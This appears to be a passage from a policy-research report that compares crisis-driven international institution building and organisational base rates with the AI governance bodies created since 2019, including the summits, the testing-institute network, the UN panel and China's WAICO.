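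Negotiators missed the original May 2026 deadline for the pandemic agreement's annex, and the assembly had to consider extending their work by up to a year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reported that the WHO's director-general urged them to finish in early November, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo. The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text. Members now aim to complete the annex by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they have scheduled three more rounds between January and March. Once the assembly adopts the annex, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to take effect.

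Even then, the agreement will give the organisation no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Some responses to COVID-19 came faster, including a joint vaccine-buying scheme in 2020, a pandemic preparedness fund in 2022 and amendments to the existing health regulations in 2024. Governments found it easier to pool money and amend old rules than to agree on permanent obligations to each other. Fearon's bargaining model predicts this, because states hold out longer over terms that will last.

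The pandemic also doesn't fit the definition of a focusing event well. It spread over months and lasted for years, so governments faced their worst periods at different times. Many were competing for masks and vaccines when they might have been designing a common system. By the time they negotiated, public attention had begun to fade. The United States announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2025 and took no part in the final agreement.

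### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, when the damage was still mainly a prediction. It was a framework convention, meaning it committed states to research and cooperation but left binding limits to later agreements. Governments had tried and failed to agree on limits alongside the convention, so they asked the UN's environment programme to continue the talks and aimed for a result in 1987.

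In May 1985, British scientists published evidence of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, on 16 September 1987. It required richer members to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

Scientists had not yet established the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole's discovery had little influence on the talks. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also come to support international limits in 1986, and the US Congress was considering trade restrictions against countries that did not act. The discovery probably affected the public mood more than the text of the treaty. Its effect was clearer afterwards, when firm evidence that CFCs were responsible helped persuade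 governments to agree in 1990 to phase them out completely.

The ozone case shows that states can create a framework before a crisis and tighten it when the evidence improves. It also shows that a scientific finding can prompt governments to act without a deadly disaster, although in this case industry could develop substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and expected to sell them.

### Whether major change requires crisis

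Chesterman claims that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". His examples include the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima. He acknowledges that governments sometimes act swiftly, as they did on ozone, but contrasts this with climate change, where action remains difficult even though scientists largely agree about the problem.

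The world wars are the best evidence that disasters produce new institutions. The IAEA is weaker evidence because it opened twelve years after Hiroshima. If we allow a gap that long, we could find a crisis behind almost any organisation. A fairer test would set the maximum gap beforehand. If we allow two years, the IEA, the Chernobyl conventions and the Financial Stability Board pass, but the IAEA does not. The Additional Protocol also fails, because it came six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991.

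Intelsat and the WTO also grew without a disaster. Chesterman could answer that these changes were not major enough, but that would be hard to argue about the WTO, given its enforcement powers.

States can build institutions in calm periods when most of them expect to gain directly, as they did from satellites and trade. They seem more likely to need a shock before they accept outside scrutiny or costs whose benefits are uncertain. That would apply to inspections of AI companies, but might not apply to common testing standards. In either case, a crisis is not enough to produce a new institution, as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and COVID-19 show.

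### What the fast cases had in common

The table gives the interval from each shock to the adoption or signature of the main international response.

| Shock | Response | Interval | Did harm cross borders? | What was ready? | Did the key states want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, October 1973 | International Energy Agency | 13 months | Yes | OECD and its oil-sharing rules | Yes, except France |
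| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions | 5 months | Yes | IAEA and two sets of guidelines | Yes |
| Lehman's collapse, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board | 6.5 months | Yes | Financial Stability Forum and its recommendations | Yes |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | Yes | Vienna Convention and continuing talks | Yes, by 1987 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Non-binding guidelines | 5 to 6 years | Hardly | IAEA, but no agreed text | Not urgently |
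| Bhopal, December 1984 | Labour convention | 8.5 years | No | International Labour Organization, but no draft | Little sign of it |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, not in force | 5.3 years | Yes | World Health Organization and its regulations | Divided |

COVID-19 is the most informative of the slow cases because it caused cross-border harm and a forum for negotiation already existed, but countries did not reach an agreement quickly. The negotiators had a much broader task than those who wrote the Chernobyl conventions, and they had to divide scarce goods between countries. The IEA's task was also broader than accident notification, but its founders concentrated first on the urgent problem of sharing oil.

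The three fastest responses also didn't have to wait for many parliaments to ratify a treaty. The IEA's members applied their treaty provisionally, the notification convention needed only three states to take effect, and the Financial Stability Board needed no treaty at all. Kingdon's policy windows close quickly, so these legal details may determine whether an agreement takes effect while governments still care about it. For AI, a duty to report serious incidents would most closely resemble the fast cases, especially if a few governments could start it on their own. A system for licensing frontier models would be closer to the reactor safety rules, which took eight years.

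Six or seven cases are too few to establish which of these features matters. Three responses were fast and three were slow, leaving aside ozone, which was mixed. A feature that appears in three of these six cases at random has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in exactly the three fast ones. Among four unrelated features like this, the chance that at least one matches the fast cases perfectly is 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). Hindsight may also bias the judgements in the table, since it is easy to conclude that the key states wanted an agreement once they have signed it.

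## Statistics on the birth, growth and death of international organisations

Case histories cover only the organisations that somebody found worth writing about. A few researchers have instead tried to list every organisation of a certain kind, including obscure ones and failures, and record what happened to each. Their counts give base rates, meaning the share of similar cases that had a particular outcome.

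### How many organisations die

Of 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015, according to *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018). All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The Correlates of War list, an older and widely used dataset, has 178 deaths among 528 organisations, or 34 per cent. Both rates are at odds with the assumption, made by many scholars, that international organisations rarely disappear.

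These figures overstate how often cooperation ends, because they include organisations that others replaced or absorbed. For example, the League of Nations counts as a death, although the United Nations took over several of its functions. Of the 218 dead organisations, states replaced 61, merged 40 into other bodies, dissolved 58, let 4 expire and abandoned 48. The few others ended in unknown ways. Counting only the dissolved, expired and abandoned organisations gives a death rate of about 20 per cent.

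The 61 successions suggest that governments replace organisations more often than we would expect if, as Jupille and colleagues theorise, they create a new body only as a last resort. But the dataset does not count successful reforms, so it cannot show how often governments chose to replace an organisation rather than reform it.

The dead organisations lasted 23 years on average. Of the 561 organisations in the dataset, 47 (about 8 per cent) ended within ten years, and at least 20 per cent ended within twenty. The newest dates from 2005, so all had at least ten years in which to fail. The risk was highest in the first three decades and then declined. The count probably misses some recent failures, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni classed inactive organisations as dead only after ten years.

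Wars and shifts in power sharply raised the death rate of international organisations. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations ended. The share was 5 per cent in the 1980s and rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. A follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also identified outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

Technical organisations survived these shocks best. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the First World War or the decade after it. These included both security organisations but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, which covers the whole two centuries, technical organisations had about a 40 per cent lower risk of ending than economic ones. Security organisations had about an 80 per cent higher risk than economic ones, but only if replaced and merged organisations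 count as survivors.

Survival also varied with membership. By 2015, 28 per cent of global organisations had died, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. Each additional member was associated with a risk of death about 3 per cent lower, but this may be because successful organisations attract members. In the same model, the estimated risk for European organisations is seven times that for global ones. This estimate is less reliable than the simple percentages because the model includes region and membership rules as separate variables, although the two nearly coincide.

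*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that an international organisation's risk of death grows with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tended to survive when the dominant state in their region left. Many of these states later returned, often after reforms. Large organisations are less likely to die than small ones. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

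### Alive but inactive

An organisation can keep its legal existence and its office while doing almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classed about 52 per cent as alive and functioning, 10 per cent as essentially dead and 38 per cent as "zombies". About four in ten of those that still existed therefore did little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and carry out policy independently. The causation may also run the other way, since talented people prefer to work at active organisations.

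Zombie organisations sometimes recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Under the ten-year rule, it would have counted as dead for part of that time, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organisations inactive for that long stay inactive.

Gray's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), recommended tracking an organisation's meetings and output separately and comparing both with its own past. If meetings continue while output falls, the organisation is probably stagnating, although it may also be preparing to change. For example, the body that coordinated American aid to Europe after the Second World War kept meeting in the late 1950s with less and less to do. In 1961 its members turned it into the OECD, with new work on economic policy, data and reviews of countries. By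 this test, an annual series of AI summits could be stagnating if it no longer produces anything that governments or companies use.

### How often informal bodies become formal

States founded far fewer treaty organisations after the 1990s, while the number of informal bodies has grown quickly since the 1980s. Of the 149 informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal identified from 1815 onwards, 32 per cent deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organisations. States apparently choose informal bodies most often in areas where they guard their independence most closely. The informal bodies have 24 members on average and the formal ones 37. *The new terrain of global governance*, a rival dataset that includes any organisation with a non-binding founding text, found formal and informal organisations similar in size, so the difference in membership depends on how informal bodies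 are defined.

The 149 bodies had the following fates by 2017.

| Fate | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 | 63% |
| Gained a permanent secretariat only | 21 | 14% |
| Gained a treaty only | 4 | 3% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
| Died without replacement | 19 | 13% |

Vabulas and Snidal called informal bodies remarkably durable, comparing their 13 per cent death rate with the 34 per cent for formal organisations in the Correlates of War list. Much of this gap arises because they did not count a replaced informal body as dead, whereas the figure for formal organisations includes replacements and mergers. The 20 per cent above is a fairer comparison, but it still favours informal bodies, because they are younger and have had less time to fail, and because those that collapsed quickly are the hardest to find in the records.

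The 11 bodies that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average to do so. The Inter-American System, which took 122 years to become the Organization of American States, alone accounts for about 11 years of that average. The typical process was therefore probably faster than the average, but still slow.

### Who designs new organisations, and how much power they gain

According to a 1990s count cited by Tana Johnson, staff of existing international organisations had helped to create about two-thirds of those then operating. Their help ranged from organising meetings to shaping the design. Johnson (2016) argues in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* that this involvement makes the new bodies harder to control. But the reason may instead be that governments invite staff to help mainly when they are already willing to create an independent body.

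To study whether organisations gain authority as they age, Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues scored the written rules of 76 organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010 (*Measuring International Authority*, 2017). They separated delegation, in which states hand tasks to independent bodies such as secretariats and courts, from pooling, in which states give up their vetoes and accept collective decisions. On average, delegation increased over the period, while pooling changed less. They later found that organisations serving a community of states across many subjects tended to take on new policy areas, while those with one specific task mostly kept to it.

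The 76 organisations all had a substantial permanent staff, so the sample leaves out many weak bodies and probably exaggerates how often authority grows. An organisation can also have less power in practice than its written rules give it. For example, the OPCW's power to carry out short-notice inspections has long gone unused.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

An organisation can survive and gain authority without changing what governments do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of 82. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The review found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

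To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, they converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 both give a Z-statistic of 2, although the first effect is ten times as large. The method is therefore better at showing whether treaties had a detectable effect than how large it was. The studies also cover only a tiny part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and researchers choose treaties with usable data. Security treaties are especially hard to study this way, because nobody can observe the wars or weapons programmes that a treaty prevented.

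Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman gave financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. This is discouraging for proposals to monitor AI companies without agreeing on penalties, though monitoring would still be useful because states cannot fairly punish a violation that nobody has detected. The association also doesn't prove that penalties cause compliance. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with enforcement may have started with more willing members.

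Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that treaties on trade and finance worked with or without enforcement. This fits the theory that agreements hold more easily when members gain directly from keeping them.

Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, perhaps because large forums weaken a text to make it acceptable to everyone. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reported much smaller effects when measured from ratification and none from entry into force. The researchers concluded that treaties work mainly by changing norms, not through their legal force. Another possible explanation is that governments change their laws in advance, leaving little to do when the treaty takes effect.

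Some treaties may have done harm. The researchers linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, possibly because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences for ignoring it. But nearly every country has joined the convention, so there are few non-members to compare with its members.

### What the base rates suggest for AI

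We can turn the counts into rough chances for a new body's first ten years. The 94 bodies that are still informal are 19 years old on average, or about 1,800 years in total. Dividing the 36 bodies that gained a treaty, a secretariat or both by those years gives a chance of about 2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over ten years. The same method gives ten-year chances of 6 per cent for gaining both and 10 per cent for dying. All three estimates are slightly too high because the calculation omits the years that the other 55 bodies spent as informal bodies. It also assumes that each chance is the same every year.

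| Outcome | Sample | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Formal organisation ends within ten years | 561 formal organisations | 8% |
| Organisation exists but does little | Economic organisations since 1950 | 38% at any age |
| Informal body dies within ten years | 149 informal bodies | About 10% |
| Informal body gains a treaty or a secretariat within ten years | 149 informal bodies | Up to 18% |
| Informal body gains both within ten years | 149 informal bodies | Up to 6% |

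A new AI body will therefore probably still exist after ten years, but it has perhaps only an even chance of doing substantial work. An informal body is unlikely to become a full organisation in that time. The treaty research gives no such probability that a body will change behaviour, but it suggests that a broad agreement without penalties is less likely to do so than a small group whose members gain from complying.

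These rates are only a starting point, partly because many AI arrangements fall outside the samples. An AI summit series resembles the informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal counted, but their count leaves out networks, such as those of testing institutes. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded bodies that existing organisations create, such as UN panels. Earlier research cited in that work found that such bodies died at a higher rate during the 1980s and early 1990s.

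It is also unclear whether cooperation on AI is more like technical or security cooperation. A body that maintains testing standards resembles the technical organisations that survived world wars, while a pact to limit military AI resembles the security organisations that did not. If rivalry between the United States and China worsens, the death rates of the 1930s and 1940s may be a better guide than the average. But governments might formalise their cooperation much faster than in most of these cases if they come to see AI as an urgent danger.

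Speed also matters more to the success of an international organisation for AI. In most fields, an organisation that takes fifteen years to acquire inspectors can still be useful, but if an AI organisation takes that long, the systems it was meant to inspect may be many generations out of date.

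## What the AI arrangements created since 2019 have become

Governments agreed their first principles on AI in May 2019, so these arrangements have a record of at most seven and a half years. In that time, governments have added AI to the work of existing organisations and created new forums solely for it. Companies and campaigners take part in both, but Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out, and that they do so through soft law.

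### The OECD and the G7

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI, on matters such as transparency, security and accountability. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The OECD revised its text in May 2024, adding for example that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. By then 47 governments (counting the European Union as one) had adopted the principles. The principles are not binding, but the OECD's permanent staff collect national AI policies and track AI incidents reported in the news. The EU's AI Act bases its definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's.

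The Global Partnership on AI grew out of the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018. It started in June 2020 with 15 members, after the United States dropped its objections, and ran expert projects from centres in Montreal and Paris. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work. The merger brought it to 44 members and gave it steadier staff, but it lost most of its separate identity.

The G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code lists 11 actions, including testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code, and 20 organisations had filed by April. These reports are the closest thing to regular international reporting by AI companies. But companies choose whether to take part, and nobody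 is responsible for checking their answers.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summits initially focused on the most dangerous systems. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These were the most specific promises made at any of the summits, although each company set its own limits and judged its own compliance.

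France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and jobs. Chesterman recounts that many attendees thought it was more a trade show promoting AI than a forum on managing it. About 60 countries and organisations signed the closing statement, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text did too little on national security and gave no practical clarity about global governance.

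The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in Delhi in February 2026, emphasised development and access. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, had endorsed its declaration by the end. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

The summits have therefore attracted more signatories but committed them to less. By Gray's test, which compares meetings with output, they would be stagnating as a forum for limiting dangerous AI, though not necessarily for spreading AI's benefits. They still have no secretariat. Each host chooses the theme and supplies the staff, so no official is responsible for following up at one summit on the promises made at the last. The summits' most durable products, the network of testing institutes and the International AI Safety Report, are projects that other people run between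 meetings.

### The testing institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China was not a member.

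The network's main achievement is a series of joint tests. In the first, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on one of Meta's Llama models and compared the results. They found that small differences in method, such as how a tester words a question, could change a model's score. Later tests covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. This work matters for any future agreement because two governments cannot enforce a limit on a dangerous ability if their testers measure it differently.

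In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

The new names reflect a change of purpose, but the work changed less than they suggest. The British institute kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the network was already doing mostly measurement. The network did drop the suggestion that its members share a view of which systems are safe enough to release. That may have helped it survive, since the American administration objected to the language of AI safety but had its own reasons to want good tests. The network still depends on national institutes for staff and money, and on companies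 for access to unreleased models.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute provides its secretariat. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. AI was changing too fast for an annual publication, so the team issued two shorter updates that autumn. A second full edition followed in February 2026, this time without American backing.

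The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with different policies to support it. It relies mostly on published research and what companies disclose. It has made scientific assessment, the first step on the UN's ladder of functions, a regular activity, even though it has no treaty or organisation of its own. It therefore depends on the British government, which could stop paying for it.

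### A treaty that few states are bound by

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first treaty on AI meant to bind states from several continents. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, and it let other countries join the negotiations. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day.

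Parties to the convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights a system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Each state may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks in another way. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention therefore contains little on the frontier risks that worry many advocates of an inspecting agency.

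The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote in August that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The European Commission had sent EU governments the text for approval more than a year earlier, in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Once the treaty is in force, states will report their actions to a conference of the parties. The treaty has no inspectors and leaves supervision to bodies that each state sets up at home.

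According to ENSURED's study of the negotiations, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the convention's value will probably depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. That seems right, because EU members already have stricter rules in the AI Act.

### The UN chooses light institutions

In September 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers, and it proposed seven lighter measures instead. It had received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 sets of discussions involving over 500 experts. Governments and UN officials have since carried out some of the measures.

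| Proposal in 2024 | Main result so far |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel with an annual report | The General Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | An annual Global Dialogue, first held in July 2026 |
| Exchange for AI standards | Standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
| Network of training centres | Various training programmes, but no single network on the proposed scale |
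| Global fund for AI | The Secretary-General set a target of $3 billion in February 2026 |
| Framework for training data | A UN working group on data governance, with a wider subject than AI |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for digital and emerging technologies, from January 2025 |

The measures that cost least have made the most progress. Chesterman recalls that governments at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024 had "no appetite and even less money" for any ambitious institutional structure. They did agree on the Global Digital Compact, which promised the panel and the dialogue but left their design to be settled later. The General Assembly did not adopt terms of reference for them until 26 August 2025, when it did so without a vote.

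Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity, and at most two may share a nationality or employer. Every year the panel summarises existing research for the Global Dialogue. The summary should inform policy without prescribing it, and the panel may not deal with military AI. Its coverage overlaps with that of the International AI Safety Report, but its members answer to no single host government, and every UN member state had a say in appointing them.

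The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first regular AI forum open to all UN members, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027. Its open membership addresses the Advisory Body's complaint that earlier initiatives left countries out. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* reports that Iran's delegate used the meeting to make five suggestions, including a regional AI academy, a joint fund for start-ups and rules against using AI in attacks on civilians. The Dialogue cannot resolve the Advisory Body's complaint about resources. The Advisory Body had found that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.

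Neither the UN panel nor the dialogue can produce binding rules, and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. Magliveras dismisses the whole UN effort for these reasons, but governments never intended either body to produce a treaty. It is fairer to judge them by whether they give states enough shared understanding to negotiate one, and after a single meeting it is too soon to know.

### American opposition

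The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024 and persuaded more than 120 countries to co-sponsor it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the next president, Donald Trump, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel five months later, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

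Up to the summer of 2026, the administration accepted voluntary texts and technical work among partners but opposed anything that might give a UN body influence over American companies. It endorsed the Delhi declaration in the same month as the vote on the panel, and its testing centre stayed in the network of institutes. It opposed even a panel that only writes summaries, perhaps because officials expected the panel's findings to become the basis for rules later. In September, it agreed to direct talks on AI with China.

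China had meanwhile presented itself as a supporter of the UN. It sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024, and backed the panel and the dialogue. It also began building its own organisation.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. No major Western democracy signed, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came to Shanghai for the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates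 first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, the WAICO agreement provides for a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no conditions. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members train people, coordinate members' strategies and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source software. None of these functions involves inspecting a company or penalising a member.

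Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes. WAICO may also earn money from its projects. It may accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves them and they do not distort WAICO's purposes. That condition will need enforcing, because a company could donate while hoping to sell to WAICO's members through the matching platform.

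WAICO's voting rules make it easier to reach a decision than those of most bodies that work by consensus. If the Council cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and two-thirds of all members make a quorum. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes are enough at that attendance if nobody abstains. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and 18 votes are enough. A little under half the membership could therefore decide for everyone, which might let WAICO act faster than a UN forum but would also make it easier for China to win votes with a loyal group of members.

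The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that WAICO could then start with three members, two of whom would form a quorum, and that a single vote could decide matters. That would require the other member present to abstain, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. The low threshold does protect WAICO from the kind of delay that affects the nuclear test ban treaty, which has not taken effect after thirty years because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first.

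By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify its founding agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement by government decree later that month. It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date both the decree and the agreement take effect, but doesn't name a third state that has ratified.

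WAICO's members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran asked for a department of AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Military AI is outside WAICO's remit, but another Iranian official used the meeting to condemn its use in the war against Iran. Members may find it hard to keep military AI out of their discussions.

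WAICO is the only new treaty organisation for AI, and it did not grow out of any of the lighter arrangements. China took a year to get from proposing it to a signed treaty, while Eisenhower's plan for a nuclear agency took almost three years. But the nuclear agency's statute included a right to inspect, whereas WAICO mostly offers its members help. WAICO's creation fits poorly with Jupille and colleagues' theory that states create new bodies only when they cannot use or change an old one, since the UN's own AI bodies were just starting work.

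### How WAICO compares with fourteen others

Robert Keohane and Julia Morse's theory may explain it better. They have described how states that dislike the terms of existing institutions create rival ones. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI by coding fifteen international instruments and bodies from their public documents. They finished in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they scored WAICO on its proposed design.

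The study records whom each arrangement admits, on a scale from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. It also rates how much each founding text emphasises various principles, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1, and combines five of the ratings into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scores +2 on this index, the EU's AI Act −2, and the G7 code and the Council of Europe convention −1.5 each. The UN panel and dialogue, coded together, score 0. All eight Western-led arrangements score below zero. None of them puts development at the centre of its agenda, while six of the other seven arrangements do. Only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance. They think WAICO's design best fits the role of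 a place where developing countries agree on a common position to take elsewhere, though they do not predict what it will achieve.

The general contrast is convincing, but the claim that WAICO fills an empty space depends on where one draws the boundary. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics also has universal membership and the highest score for development, and its orientation score is +1, against +1.5 for China's initiative, so a slightly wider boundary would include it. The index also adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3 and its midpoint is 0.5. A text that stressed all five principles equally would score +1, on the same side as WAICO.

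The study also covers only fifteen cases from a field of more than a hundred, and they mix laws, declarations and organisations. The researchers did not test whether different coders would give the same scores. Independent coding is more desirable because four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though that is no reason to dismiss the results. The team has published its data so that others can try coding the cases themselves.

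The study also gives a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO received 1 out of 5, the joint lowest score. The agreement signed in July provides for all five, so the same method could now give WAICO a 5 on paper, compared with 4 each for the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention. The scale counts an arrangement's formal features and does not measure its power to make anyone act.

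The signing of WAICO's treaty allows a first check of three predictions by Guey and colleagues. They correctly predicted that its members would come mainly from developing countries and that the treaty would impose no political test. Both predictions were fairly safe, because China had already announced that it wanted an open organisation for the global South. The third prediction, that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, seems to be holding, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

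### Which functions have grown

The table compares the arrangements on five of the six dimensions of completeness. It leaves out the sixth, enforcement, because none of the arrangements can do more than damage the reputation of a state or company that breaks a commitment on advanced AI.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Membership | Staff and money | Mandate | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
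| OECD principles and Global Partnership | Non-binding | 44 in the partnership, without China | OECD staff and budget | Principles, policy data, expert projects | None for AI models |
| Hiroshima process | Voluntary code | G7, with other supporters | Borrowed from the OECD | Conduct of developers | Companies report on themselves |
| Summits | Declarations | 88 endorsed the last one | The host's | Changes with the host | None |
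| Network of testing institutes | Informal | Ten founders, without China | National institutes | Methods of testing | Joint tests, with companies' consent |
| International AI Safety Report | Summit mandate | Experts, with over 30 countries and bodies involved | British secretariat | Science of general-purpose AI | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, no ratifications as of August 2026, by Magliveras's account | Mainly European signatories | Council of Europe staff | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Reports by states, once in force |
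| UN panel and dialogue | General Assembly resolution | All UN members | UN staff, unpaid experts | Science and discussion, civilian only | None |
| WAICO | Treaty, entry into force unclear | 38 signatories, without the United States | Secretariat and dues planned | Access, training, coordination | None |

Scientific assessment has grown the most. In 2019 no international body regularly assessed the risks of advanced AI, and now two panels do. Dialogue has grown nearly as much, in that governments with no AI industry can now attend a yearly UN meeting on AI. The summits show that more dialogue has not always led to more agreement on dangerous systems. Testing methods have also improved, through a little-known network.

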